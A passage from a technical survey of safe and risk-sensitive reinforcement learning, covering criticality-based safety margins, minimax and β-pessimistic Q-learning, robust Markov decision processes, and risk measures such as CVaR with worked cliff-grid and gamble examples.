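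Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, was a harder test. One agent used a criticality function that a person had designed from the distance of the ball. It drew level with the built-in opponent after about 3,500 games, roughly twice as fast as a standard deep Q-learning agent. A second agent estimated criticality from the variance of its own action values, and did only slightly better than an agent that used complete returns without criticality. Its estimates were correctly lower when the ball was moving away, but they varied less between states than the human-designed ones. The second agent still had to learn what was already built into the human-designed function, and a learner has the same difficulty when it estimates its own gap.

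The algorithm changes what the agent learns from each move, but exploration followed the same schedule whether or not a state was critical. The method could therefore reduce harm during training only by shortening the training.

### Comparing the gap with measured losses

None of these experiments checked whether a large gap in a given state really means that a mistake there is costly. Researchers had usually tested criticality measures by disturbing an agent at the moments with the highest scores and checking whether its return fell. Such a test exposes false alarms, but it misses dangerous moments with low scores. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a reference value for every moment, and they expanded the work in their 2024 study. The reference value is true criticality, the expected loss from n random actions in a row:

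c(t,n) = E[return if the agent follows its policy from time t] − E[return if it first takes n random actions].

To estimate it, Grushin and colleagues save the state of the game at time t and let the agent play on. Then they restore that state, replace the next n actions with random ones, let the agent continue, and record how much lower the return is. They repeat this at least ten times and continue until the average is 95% likely to be within 0.2 of the true value. They count rewards over 459 steps because, with a discount factor of 0.99, later rewards have less than 1% of their original weight. Collecting the data for two games and two agents took about a week on one computer. The method needs a simulator that can restore an earlier state, and it is far too slow to use while an agent is acting.

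Real-time use requires a quick substitute, which they call proxy criticality. It came from research on attacks against agents, where the attacker wants to interfere at the moments that matter most. They tested two kinds of agent, APE-X and A3C. APE-X learns action values, so its proxy is the gap between the best and worst action values. A3C learns action probabilities, and its proxy is the difference between the largest and smallest log probabilities. Only the APE-X results test the gap as this report defines it.

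Grushin and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes for each combination of game (Pong or Beamrider) and agent, and measured one moment in each episode with n set to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. They picked half of the moments at random. Because most moments have a low proxy value, they picked the other half to cover the range of proxy values evenly.

The relationship between proxy and true criticality was weak and noisy. Grushin and colleagues show it in density plots and give no correlation coefficients. For the A3C agent in Beamrider, many moments with the highest proxy values had a true criticality of about zero when n was 4 or less. In Pong, the A3C agent's proxy seemed to underestimate the importance of a middle range of situations, even though the agent won nearly every point. A network that plays well may therefore still give a poor estimate of which moments matter. Other researchers had earlier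 compared the measure this proxy comes from with EDGE, which trains a separate model to predict an episode's total reward. EDGE performed better, but the tests were limited.

### How to read off a safety margin

A safety margin is an estimate, based on the noisy proxy, of how many mistakes the agent can make before the loss becomes unacceptable. For each proxy value and each number of mistakes n, Grushin and colleagues find the level below which 95% of the measured true criticalities lie. The user chooses a tolerance ζ, the largest acceptable loss. The margin is the largest n for which the 95% level is at or below ζ, provided the same holds for every smaller n they tested.

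For example, suppose that at the agent's current proxy value the 95% levels are 0.1 for one random action, 0.3 for two, 0.6 for four and 1.4 for eight. The margin is then two with a tolerance of 0.5 and four with a tolerance of 1.0. The agent can look up the margin in a table at every step.

Grushin and colleagues checked the levels on 200 moments that they had not used to compute them. Ideally 95% of the losses would fall below the line, and between 93% and 100% did, depending on the game, the agent and n. They also roughly estimated that sampling error could push the levels off by 8 to 10 percentage points. A nominal 95% guarantee could therefore be closer to 85% for some proxy values, though they consider this estimate not entirely reliable.

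The guarantee also covers only the average loss at a given moment, not the loss from one unlucky sequence, because true criticality is an average over random actions. On the leftmost edge square of the cliff grid, one random action loses 26.5 points on average. With a tolerance of 30, the square would have a margin of at least one, even though one random action in four sends the agent over the edge and loses 102 points.

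### When the worst-ranked action isn't the worst

Grushin and colleagues measure true criticality with random actions rather than the action the agent ranks worst. According to the 2023 paper, this is because the agent's rankings may not reflect the policy's flaws.

Suppose an agent estimates the values of four actions as 10, 8, 7 and 5, but the third action is really worth −100. Making the agent take its lowest-ranked action would lower the value by only 5 points. Making it act at random would lower the value by about 29 points on average, because it would sometimes pick the third action.

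Grushin and colleagues make this point about how to define the reference value, but it also applies to using the gap as a proxy. In the example, the estimated gap is 5, but the true gap is 110. The estimated gap can therefore understate the danger in the states where the agent is most mistaken.

Safety margins partly correct for this because they are based on measured losses. If many moments with a small gap are dangerous, the 95% level rises and the margin shrinks for every moment with a similar gap. Harmless moments in that group then look dangerous too. But if fewer than one in twenty small-gap moments lead to disaster, the 95% level may not move. Grushin and colleagues suggest that users who worry about such cases could use 99% confidence, which would take more data to estimate well.

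### Warnings before a failure

In the most direct test of whether the gap predicts harm, Grushin and colleagues looked at what happened just before the agent lost its ship in Beamrider. They recorded the margins over 100 episodes, and the table shows the averages.

| Agent and tolerance | 1 step before | 2 steps before | 4 steps before | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X, ζ = 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
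| APE-X, ζ = 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.50 | 4.72 |
| A3C, ζ = 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 3.09 |
| A3C, ζ = 1.0 | 2.48 | 4.00 | 3.42 | 9.20 |

Both agents' margins fell before the loss, but four steps before it, the APE-X agent's margin was still about the same as its average over the whole episode, so the gap gave almost no warning for that agent until the last two steps. The A3C agent's margin was already well below its average four steps before the loss. Even four steps give a human overseer very little time, because a step in an Atari game lasts a small fraction of a second.

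Grushin and colleagues also counted how often the proxy was in its top 5% immediately before the loss. This happened in 47% of cases for A3C, where the proxy is based on action probabilities, and in 22% for APE-X, where it is the gap in action values. Both figures are well above the roughly 5% expected by chance, but the gap in action values still missed 78% of the losses.

They conclude from the A3C figure that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of the agent's losses. They did not test this with human supervisors, and the conclusion assumes that someone who takes over one step before the ship explodes can still save it. The supervisor would also face many false alarms, since 5% of a 2,000-step episode is 100 decisions.

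### Asking for help and exploring less

An agent could call a human when its margin is low, as Grushin and colleagues intend. It could also explore less where the stakes are high, as Karino and colleagues' agent did when the variance of its action values was large. Both uses require action values that are already fairly accurate. The margins came from fully trained agents, and an agent still in training would need new measurements as its policy changed.

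*Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2019) studies advice between agents when none of them is an expert yet. Three agents learn at the same time to cover three landmarks on a ten-by-ten grid, and each can ask the others for advice. To judge how familiar a state is, each agent trains one neural network to imitate the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The imitation improves on states the agent sees often, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar state.

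An agent asks for advice when its error, which indicates how unfamiliar a state is, exceeds a threshold. Another agent answers only if it considers itself experienced enough in that state. Under importance advising, the gap in the adviser's action values must also be large, because the number of hints is limited. İlhan and colleagues describe the approach as promising but in need of further study. It does not rely on the asking agent's own gap, which may be tiny beside a cliff that the agent has never fallen off. But if none of the three agents has fallen off, the advisers' gaps may be just as misleading.

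## Action values for the worst outcome

The best-to-worst gap compares averages, so it is zero in a state where every action is the same dangerous gamble. To detect such gambles, an agent can also learn each action's worst-case value, W(s,a), which is the lowest return the action can lead to if the agent makes the best choices afterwards.

### Minimax Q-learning

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that the expected value can be a treacherous basis for decisions and introduced a version of Q-learning for worst-case values. His version minimises costs. In terms of rewards, an agent that takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in s′ makes the update

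W(s,a) ← min( W(s,a), r + γ max over a′ of W(s′,a′) ).

The formula keeps the maximum over a′ because the agent chooses its next action. It takes the minimum of the old entry and the new result because the environment determines where an action leads.

An entry can therefore fall but never rise. The update has no learning rate, so one bad result replaces the whole entry. Every entry has to start at least as high as the true worst-case value, because no experience can correct one that starts too low. A single faulty sensor reading can also leave an entry permanently too low. The entry remains too high until the agent has met the worst outcome, so García and Fernández's description of the learned value as essentially a lower bound holds only after that.

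On the dry cliff grid, minimax Q-learning lowers the entry for stepping off a square to −100 or less after the first fall from it, so a greedy agent doesn't repeat that step. A greedy Q-learning agent needed two falls from the same square before it stopped stepping off. The minimax agent may still have to fall once from every square along the edge, because each square has its own entry.

García and Fernández reproduce Heger's comparison of two policies. The first has an average return of 311 + 2γ but can return as little as 44 + 2γ. The second always returns 310 + 2γ. An agent that maximises expected return picks the first, which is one point better on average. An agent that uses the worst-case criterion picks the second, whose worst case is 266 points better. Most people would probably agree with the second choice. But the worst-case agent would still pick the second policy if the first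 averaged 10,000 with the same worst case, because only the worst outcome counts.

### The distance between the ordinary and the worst-case value

An agent that keeps both tables can subtract one from the other:

D(s,a) = Q(s,a) − W(s,a).

Here Q is calculated on the assumption that later choices maximise the average return, and W on the assumption that they maximise the worst return. The distance is never negative, because a policy that guarantees a given return also averages at least that much. It is always zero in a world without randomness. In Heger's example it is 267 for the first policy and zero for the second.

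Unlike the gap, the distance distinguishes certain outcomes from uncertain ones. In the earlier comparison, it is zero for both actions in state A, where every outcome is certain, and 100 for both in state B, where each action is an even bet between 100 and −100.

The distance is therefore a natural measure of domain risk, the possible loss from chance. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues' definition only determines whether a set of transitions is a domain risk, while the distance also measures how large the risk is in reward units. The distance includes chance at later steps, so a perfectly reliable step into state B also has a distance of 100.

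However, the distance gives a misleading picture of how likely the loss is. Suppose an action usually returns some amount, but with probability p it returns L less. Its average is pL below the usual amount and its worst case is L below, so

D = L − pL = (1 − p) × L.

For a loss of 100, the distance is 50 if the loss happens half the time and 99.9 if it happens once in a thousand tries, so the distance grows as the loss becomes rarer. It measures how far the return could fall below its expected value. An agent that must also account for how often this happens needs a separate estimate of the probability.

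### The agent that jumps off the cliff

Ignoring probabilities can produce absurd behaviour. In 2003 Gaskett tested minimax Q-learning on a cliff grid with randomness. *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Law, 2005) reports that a greedy agent learned to jump off the cliff from the start square to avoid the penalty for walking a few steps before the accident.

Suppose that each step gives a reward of −1, that a fall gives −100 and ends the episode, and that a run of bad luck can carry the agent over the cliff from any route. Jumping immediately returns −100, while walking three steps and then falling returns −103. Jumping therefore has the better worst case, even though the agent would usually reach the goal if it walked, because the worst case of every walk includes a fall.

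When the agent instead chose actions ε-greedily, it found a risky path very close to the edge. Gaskett concluded that this pessimism suits games against an opponent, who tries to bring about the worst outcome, but is inappropriate for other problems. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* similarly calls the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive".

The method also does not protect the agent from its own random moves. On the dry cliff grid, W and Q are equal, so a minimax agent learns the path along the edge, just as a Q-learning agent does. If it explores ε-greedily, it keeps falling off. The table treats a random step down as a different action with its own low value, not as an unlucky result of moving right.

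### Charging for the gap

Gaskett proposed a compromise called β-pessimistic Q-learning. It updates Q(s,a) in the usual way, a fraction at a time, towards the target

r + γ × [ (1 − w) max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) + w min over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ],

where the weight w, Gaskett's β, lies between 0 and 1. With w at zero, this is ordinary Q-learning. The expression in brackets can be rearranged:

(1 − w) max + w min = max − w × (max − min) = max − w × I(s′).

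The target is therefore the ordinary Q-learning target minus γ × w × I(s′). The agent receives a penalty for entering any state with a large best-to-worst gap, and later updates propagate the penalty back to the earlier actions that lead there.

On the dry cliff grid, the gaps along the edge range from 102 to 111, so the penalties on that path total about 1,065w. One row up, each gap is 2 and the penalties total about 24w, but the path is two moves longer. If the gaps stay near their ordinary values, the agent prefers the upper row once w exceeds about 0.002.

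Law and García and Fernández both describe w = 1 as the minimax algorithm, but Heger's and Gaskett's formulas differ. Heger's update takes the worst result of an action and assumes the best choice afterwards. Gaskett's update averages over the results of an action and mixes in the worst choice afterwards. Both methods are called pessimistic, but Gaskett's guards against bad choices and Heger's against bad luck. In state B the gap between the best and worst choices is zero, so Gaskett's agent gets no penalty for entering, while Heger's agent values the state at −100. On the dry cliff, Gaskett's agent keeps away from the edge and Heger's does not.

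Gaskett's penalty is closer to that of Sarsa. For an ε-greedy agent, Sarsa in effect lowers the value of the next state by ε times the average loss from a random move there, whereas Gaskett's method lowers it by w times the largest loss.

Law reports that in Gaskett's experiments, the agent with w = 0.5 was as pessimistic as the minimax agent, although it sometimes reached the goal. This is less surprising if we read w as a probability, because an agent with w = 0.5 then plans as if it will make the worst possible choice half the time.

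### An adversary that sometimes takes control

Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019) adopt that reading in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, where w is the probability that an adversary takes control in the next state and picks the action with the lowest value. The adversary represents a rare failure or attack. A more general version allows other controllers in its place, such as one that acts at random. The agent has to know or estimate w.

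They prove that with a fixed w the action values converge to a single set of robust values. If w shrinks to zero during learning, the values converge to those of ordinary Q-learning. The gap appears in this second proof, because the pessimistic target differs from the ordinary one by at most γ × w times the largest gap in any state. For a fixed w and γ below 1, it follows that no final action value differs from the ordinary one by more than

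γ × w × (largest gap) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, w = 0.01 and a largest gap of 100, this limit is 99. A small weight can therefore change the values greatly if the agent repeatedly passes through states with large gaps.

Klima and colleagues tested the method on the cliff grid, with ε and w both at 0.1. Over the first 100 episodes, it collected more reward than Q-learning, Sarsa and a version of Sarsa that averages over the next action. The advantage was clearest when an adversary actually acted on 10% of the moves. After 100,000 episodes, the method still beat Q-learning and Sarsa and did at least as well as the averaging version. The early result matters most for safe exploration, although they measured reward and did not count falls.

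Klima and colleagues also trained agents without attacks and then tested them with attack probabilities from 0.001 to 0.2, setting w to the true probability. On the cliff grid, the results were often similar to Sarsa's, which they attribute to the small number of safe paths with low total penalties. The method's advantage was clearer in a grid with puddles, where two agents jointly steered one robot and stepping into a puddle carried a penalty of 100. Even at an attack probability of 0.001, the robot took a path as short as Q-learning's but farther from the puddles. When they kept w at 0.1 and varied the true probability, the method still outperformed the alternatives in most cases.

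The agent can prepare for attacks it has never experienced because it takes the minimum from its own table of action values. But the table must contain a realistic value for the harmful action, which an agent on the cliff grid learns by falling.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) show in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* that the same mixture gives the exact value of the best policy against such an adversary in tasks with a fixed number of steps. The earlier *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) defined this problem and proved that the agent has an optimal policy with one fixed action per state, so it gains nothing by randomising. Liu and colleagues' algorithm needs about as many episodes as ordinary reinforcement learning does at best, up to logarithmic factors. During training, however,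 it deliberately takes, with the adversary's probability, the action it currently estimates to be worst. That is acceptable in a simulator, where Liu and colleagues intend the algorithm to be trained, but on a physical robot it would cause the harm that safe exploration tries to prevent.

An adversary that can choose any action may be unrealistically strong for a robot whose motors are merely imprecise. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) limits the adversary to adding a small disturbance to each action, much as Ciftci and colleagues limited their measure of criticality to small errors.

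*Balanced Q-learning* (2021) also mixes the maximum and minimum, but to correct a statistical error rather than to make the agent cautious. When estimates are noisy, the highest is usually too high, so a target based on the maximum overestimates future return. In the earlier example of 21 equally good actions whose estimates have a standard deviation of 10, the highest estimate averages about 19 points too high and the lowest about 19 points too low, so a weight of 0.5 would cancel the error. In the same example, Gaskett's method would penalize the agent by about 38w for a gap between the best and worst actions that does not exist.

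### Ignoring rare outcomes

Another way to soften the worst case is to leave out the least likely outcomes. García and Fernández describe a criterion, also from Heger, that ignores very low returns if their combined probability is below a set threshold. The value of a policy is then the worst remaining return.

In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a certain −13 and a gamble that returns −11 in 98 cases out of 100 and −111 in the other two. With a cut-off of 1%, the gamble is worth −111, so the agent picks the certain −13. With a cut-off of 5%, the gamble is worth −11, so the agent picks the gamble. The size of the ignored loss does not affect its choice, so it would accept the gamble even if the rare outcome were −1,000,000. CVaR is milder than the full worst case but still accounts for the size of rare losses, because it averages the worst outcomes instead of discarding them.

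The probability cut-off has to apply to the return of the whole episode. Suppose an agent takes ten steps along an icy edge, with a 5% chance of slipping and falling at each step. A 10% cut-off applied to each step would ignore every fall, even though the chance of at least one fall per crossing is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

### Mixing in the worst experience

Malfaz and Salichs, in *Learning to avoid risky actions*, keep every outcome but let the designer decide how much the worst one counts. Their agent learns ordinary action values and, in a separate table, worst-case values with Heger's update. It then chooses the action with the highest mixture, which they liken to fear:

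F(s,a) = d × Q(s,a) + (1 − d) × W(s,a).

The number d, between 0 and 1, is the agent's "daring factor". The agent uses the mixture only for actions whose worst-case value is at or below a threshold, and otherwise relies on Q alone. The formula can also be written as

F(s,a) = Q(s,a) − (1 − d) × D(s,a),

where D is the distance defined above. This has the same form as Gaskett's rule, but the charge is for possible bad luck instead of possible bad choices.

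They tested the idea in a text-based virtual world where an agent has to relieve its hunger, thirst and weakness. Food, water and medicine each relieve one need. An elixir relieves all three 95% of the time, but otherwise it is a poison that makes all three considerably worse. The agent first learned for 45,000 steps, then ran for six periods of 5,000 steps, each with a lower daring factor.

| Daring factor d | Times the agent drank the elixir | Poisonings |
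|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 68 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 68 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 21 | 2 |
| 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.8 the agent ate food when it was hungry but still sometimes drank the elixir when it was thirsty, because the mixed values of water and elixir were then very close. Below 0.8 it avoided the elixir completely and also stopped fetching it. The results come from a single run with too few poisonings to compare, but the change in what the agent drank is clear.

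Because Q and W stay in separate tables, a designer can change the daring factor at any time without retraining the agent, whereas Gaskett's method builds the weight into the learned values. Separate tables also avoid the distortion of true long-term values that García and Fernández object to in changed objectives. Malfaz and Salichs also store the worst result for each object regardless of the agent's needs at the time, so an agent poisoned by the elixir while thirsty is also wary of it when hungry.

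But the agent used the mixture only after learning. During learning, it explored by Boltzmann action selection, and the elixir poisoned it repeatedly. The mixture could also guide exploration, but only after a first poisoning, because until then the worst-case value does not reflect the danger.

### The worst case over models

The worst-case value covers bad luck in a world whose possible outcomes the agent has already seen. Often the agent is also unsure how the world works. It may have learned its model, the probabilities with which each action leads to each state, from noisy or insufficient data, or the world may have changed since. A robust Markov decision process deals with this by replacing the single model with an uncertainty set P of possible models. The agent looks for the policy that solves

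max over policies π of min over models p in P of E[return | π, p].

This criterion is milder than Heger's because the agent averages over chance within each model and assumes the worst only about which model is correct. The objective therefore addresses epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose the agent knows that the squares along the cliff edge are icy but not how slippery they are. In one model it slips off on one step in 1,000, and in the other on one step in 20. After a fall, it returns to the start and tries the same route again. The average returns are as follows.

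| Route | Slips on 1 step in 1,000 | Slips on 1 step in 20 | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | −14.1 | −84.1 | −84.1 |
| One row higher | −15 | −15 | −15 |

The robust policy takes the higher row. If data rule out the second model, it switches to the edge, which is better by 0.9 on average. A minimax agent that has slipped once on each icy square would never go back, because a fall remains possible in both models. An agent that averages over the two models would walk along the edge if it assigned the slippery one a probability below about 1.3%. The robust agent ignores that probability as long as the slippery model is in the set.

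The robust agent needs experience on the ice to rule out the slippery model, but its policy can keep it off the ice. Its uncertainty then never shrinks, and it takes the longer route indefinitely even if the edge is nearly safe. The robust objective determines which policy is best for a given set of models but does not reward exploration that would make the set smaller.

If the designer can specify the possible models separately for each state and action, as a set P(s,a), the agent can compute robust action values step by step:

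Q(s,a) = min over p in P(s,a) of Σ over s′ of p(s′) × [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ].

With only one model in each set, these are ordinary action values. If each set contains every probability distribution over the possible results, the minimum puts all the probability on the worst result, and the formula gives Heger's worst-case values. The size of the set therefore controls how cautious the agent is. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* uses a single number to adjust an agent's pessimism by enlarging or shrinking its set of world-models.

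Specifying the sets separately makes the calculation easier but can add caution that the evidence doesn't support. Suppose the agent knows that either the left or the right half of the edge is icy, but not both. Taking the minimum independently at each square treats the whole edge as icy, so the agent plans for a situation it knows is impossible.

### How much of the caution is useful

Large uncertainty sets can also make an agent too cautious when it is unsure which state it is in. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, study attackers that alter what an agent observes but leave the world unchanged. The remedy is similar to the one for an uncertain model. The agent tracks which states fit its observations and past actions, and picks the action whose lowest value over those states is highest.

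In their grid world, this rule was overly cautious when no attacker was present, because the set rarely narrowed to a single state. On the cliff grid, for example, suppose the agent knows only that it is either directly above the goal or one square to the left, above the last square of the cliff. Moving down is worth −1 in the first case and about −113 in the second. Moving right is worth about −2 in both, so the agent moves right. If moves sometimes fail, it can never be certain that it has arrived above the goal, so it may keep moving right into the wall and never finish.

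Venkatesh and colleagues also tested which part of the method protects the agent. The original method uses the worst case twice, in the learning target and in the choice of actions after training. They compared it with a variant that collects data with the cautious rule but learns with the ordinary Q-learning target, and tested both sets of learned values by choosing actions cautiously and greedily. On the grid, a continuous version of the grid, and a cart-pole balancing task, most of the protection came from choosing actions cautiously after training. The pessimistic target added a smaller gain on the original grid and no measurable gain on the continuous one. When the variant chose actions greedily, it did about as well under attack as standard Q-learning, so cautious data collection alone did not make the final agent robust.

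The tasks are small and the attacks affect only observations, but the results favour Malfaz and Salichs's arrangement, in which the agent learns ordinary values and applies its caution when it acts. This requires more computation, because the agent has to search its set of possible states for the worst case at every decision. But it avoids a theoretical problem with the pessimistic target, which may have no stable set of values for learning to settle on, unlike the mixture of maximum and minimum.

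## Risk measures on the distribution of returns

The average return can be high even when there is a small chance of disaster, and the worst-case value does not depend on how unlikely the disaster is. Other measures account for both the size and the probability of each possible return.

Suppose an agent can choose between a sure return of 3 and a gamble that returns 10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05. The gamble averages 4.5, so an agent that maximises expected return takes it, while a minimax agent refuses it because its worst outcome, −100, is lower than 3.

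### Variance, entropic risk, value at risk and CVaR

Write R for the return. A simple correction to the average subtracts a penalty for variance:

E[R] − k × Var(R).

The gamble's variance is 110² × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 575, and its standard deviation is about 24. The agent prefers the certain return of 3 when k is greater than 0.0026.

Entropic risk passes the return through an exponential:

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)].

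If β is negative, low returns count for much more than high ones. At β = −0.05 the gamble is worth

−20 × log(0.95 × e^(−0.5) + 0.05 × e^5) ≈ −42.

García and Fernández show that when β is close to zero, the formula is approximately E[R] + (β/2) × Var(R), so a mild entropic measure is nearly a variance penalty. At β = −0.05 the approximation gives only −10, because variance doesn't measure how lopsided the gamble is. The sign convention for β varies between papers, and García and Fernández use both. Here a negative β always means risk aversion.

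Value at risk at level α is the highest return that the agent falls short of with probability at most α. At the 10% level, the gamble's value at risk is 10, since the agent gets less than 10 only 5% of the time. Heger's criterion, which ignores the least likely low returns, gives the same number.

CVaR at level α is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. The worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes is half losses and half wins, so its CVaR at α = 0.10 is (0.05 × (−100) + 0.05 × 10) / 0.10 = −45. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. The agent takes the gamble only if α is above about 0.79.

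The table also includes a lottery ticket that returns −1 with probability 0.95 and 109 with probability 0.05. The ticket has the same mean and variance as the gamble.

| Measure | Gamble | Sure 3 | Lottery ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Standard deviation | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Mean − 0.01 × variance | −1.2 | 3 | −1.2 |
| Entropic risk, β = −0.05 | −42 | 3 | 0.0 |
| Value at risk, 10% | 10 | 3 | −1 |
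| CVaR, 10% | −45 | 3 | −1 |
| Worst case | −100 | 3 | −1 |

A variance penalty penalizes the ticket's rare prize as much as the gamble's rare loss. García and Fernández criticize it for this and for tending to underestimate rare but severe events. They add that finding the policy with the best mean minus variance is computationally intractable in general. Value at risk does worse here, because it ranks the gamble first when the loss falls entirely within the tenth of outcomes that it ignores.

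### Coherence

In 1999 Artzner and colleagues proposed conditions that a sensible risk measure should satisfy, and called measures that meet them coherent. Delage (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making*, states them for losses. For a measure ρ of returns, where higher is better, they become:

- Monotonicity: if X is never lower than Y, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y).
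- Translation invariance: ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c for any fixed amount c.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(cX) = c × ρ(X) for any c ≥ 0.
- Superadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≥ ρ(X) + ρ(Y), so that combining two gambles never makes them worse than the sum of their separate values.

The mean, CVaR and the worst case satisfy all four properties. A variance penalty violates monotonicity. For example, with k = 0.03, an agent would refuse a free coin toss that pays either 100 or nothing, because the toss scores 50 − 0.03 × 2,500 = −25.

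Entropic risk violates homogeneity. Doubling the stakes of the gamble at β = −0.05 lowers its value from −42 to −140, whereas homogeneity would give −83. That may be reasonable, since someone who can recover from losing 100 may not be able to recover from losing 200. But it also means that β depends on the units of reward, so a designer who multiplies all rewards by ten has to divide β by ten to keep the same preferences.

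Value at risk violates superadditivity. For example, three independent gambles each have a value at risk of 10 at the 10% level, or 30 in total. If the agent takes all three, it has a 14% chance of losing at least once, and the value at risk of the combination is −80. A designer who checked each gamble separately would miss this risk. CVaR rises from a sum of −135 to −88 for the combination, as superadditivity requires, because the three gambles rarely all fail together.

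### Reweighting the TD errors

An agent has to learn these values from samples, because it doesn't know the probabilities. In 2002 Mihatsch and Neuneier published a version of Q-learning in which the agent multiplies each TD error by 1 − κ if it is positive and by 1 + κ if it is negative, and then updates the table as usual. The parameter κ lies between −1 and 1, and positive values make the agent cautious.

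Suppose κ is 0.5 and the agent's estimate for the gamble is −5. A win gives a TD error of 15, which the agent halves to 7.5. A loss gives an error of −95, which the agent multiplies by 1.5 to get −142.5. Wins are 19 times as common as losses, so on average the corrections cancel and the estimate stays at −5.

In effect, the agent multiplies the odds of a loss by (1 + κ)/(1 − κ). At κ = 0.9 the factor is 19, which turns odds of 1 to 19 into even odds and gives a value of −45. This matches CVaR at 10% only because of the numbers in this example. *Risk-Sensitive Compact Decision Trees for Autonomous Execution* (2019) points out that the method approaches the worst-case criterion as κ approaches 1.

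*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* extends the idea to other functions u of the TD error δ that always increase and whose slope stays within fixed limits. With u(0) = 0 as the reference point, the action values converge to the point where the average of u(δ) is zero. The convergence proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, so the method doesn't make the learning itself safe.

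*Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) replaces the two fixed weights with a smooth, S-shaped function of the TD error. It proves that the estimate converges exactly to the entropic value if the targets (the reward plus the discounted next value) are normally distributed. Targets with a rare large loss, like those in the gamble, do not meet that condition.

For a single gamble, Mihatsch and Neuneier's weights produce a value that statisticians call an expectile. According to Delage, the mean and the risk-averse expectiles are the only coherent measures that are also elicitable, meaning that an agent can find them by minimising an average error over samples. CVaR is coherent but not elicitable, so no equally simple change to the TD error will produce it, and the agent has to estimate another quantity as well.

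### Learning the whole distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the distribution of the return rather than just its average. One version stores a list of quantiles for each state and action. The 10% quantile, for example, is the return below which one outcome in ten falls. To learn the quantile at level p, the agent raises its estimate by ηp after an outcome above it and lowers it by η(1 − p) after an outcome below it, where η is a small step size. At the 10% level the downward steps are nine times as large as the upward ones, so the estimate settles where about one outcome in ten falls below it. In longer tasks the agent updates before the final return is known, using the reward plus a quantile from the next state multiplied by the discount factor γ.

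CVaR is then the average of the lowest entries. With 20 quantiles, at 2.5%, 7.5%, ..., 97.5%, the first entry for the gamble is −100 and all the others are 10. The lowest two average −45, which is the correct CVaR. With only five quantiles, at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, every entry is 10, so the possible loss is left out. The number of quantiles therefore limits how rare a disaster the agent can represent, however much data it has.

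*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes that an agent can use such a distribution to optimise a risk measure of its total return. García and Fernández were unimpressed by an early attempt to combine learned distributions with CVaR, which had worked only on a simple task with 14 states. Deep agents have since replaced the table of quantiles with a neural network. But a good estimate of the distribution does not determine how the agent should use it from one step to the next.

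### How CVaR can reverse its own plan

An agent that always picks the action with the best CVaR may abandon its own plan. Suppose the return is 0 in 90% of episodes. In the other 10%, the agent has an accident, loses 20 points, and then has to choose between the gamble and the sure 3. Its total return is −10 or −120 with the gamble, and −17 with the sure option.

Before the episode starts, the worst tenth of outcomes is exactly the episodes with an accident, so the CVaR at 10% is the average return after an accident. This is −15.5 with the gamble and −17 with the sure 3, so the agent plans to gamble. If the accident happens, the agent recalculates. The worst tenth of the remaining outcomes now averages −65 with the gamble, so the agent takes the sure 3. This switch lowers the CVaR, as measured before the episode, from −15.5 to −17.

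The reversal happens because the worst 10% of outcomes after the accident are only the worst 1% of all episodes. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) calls an optimal policy time-consistent if it remains optimal at every later stage, whatever has happened by then. Policies that optimize the CVaR of the total return are not always time-consistent.

**Tracking the running total.** One remedy is to make the agent keep its original goal. CVaR has an equivalent form,

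CVaR(R) = max over b of ( b − E[max(b − R, 0)] / α ),

where b is a target return. The agent chooses b at the start and then minimises its expected shortfall below b. In the example, b = −10 is a best choice. After the accident the running total is −20. The gamble then falls 110 short of the target with probability 0.05, an expected shortfall of 5.5, while the sure option always falls 7 short. The agent gambles, as planned.

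If the agent faced the same choice with a running total of 0, it would take the sure 3, because the gamble would have an expected shortfall of 4.5 and the sure 3 would have none. The best action therefore depends on past rewards as well as the current state. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes algorithms that add information about past rewards to the state, which gives the agent more to learn.

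**Tracking the risk level.** The agent can store a changing value of α instead of the running total. In the example, α rises from 10% to 100% after an accident, so the agent then compares actions by their average return and chooses to gamble. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) calls keeping to the original objective in this way "precommitted" CVaR. *Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2019) proves, under its assumptions about the system, that policies based on the state and the current risk level can reach the best CVaR if the agent commits in advance to how the level will change.

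However, one such policy does not always work for every starting level. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives an example in which starting levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all lead to the same state with a current level of 50%, but each requires a different action there. A designer who wants to adjust the agent's caution later may therefore need a separate policy for each starting level.

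**Applying the measure at every step.** The third remedy changes the objective to

ρ(r₀ + γρ(r₁ + γρ(r₂ + …))),

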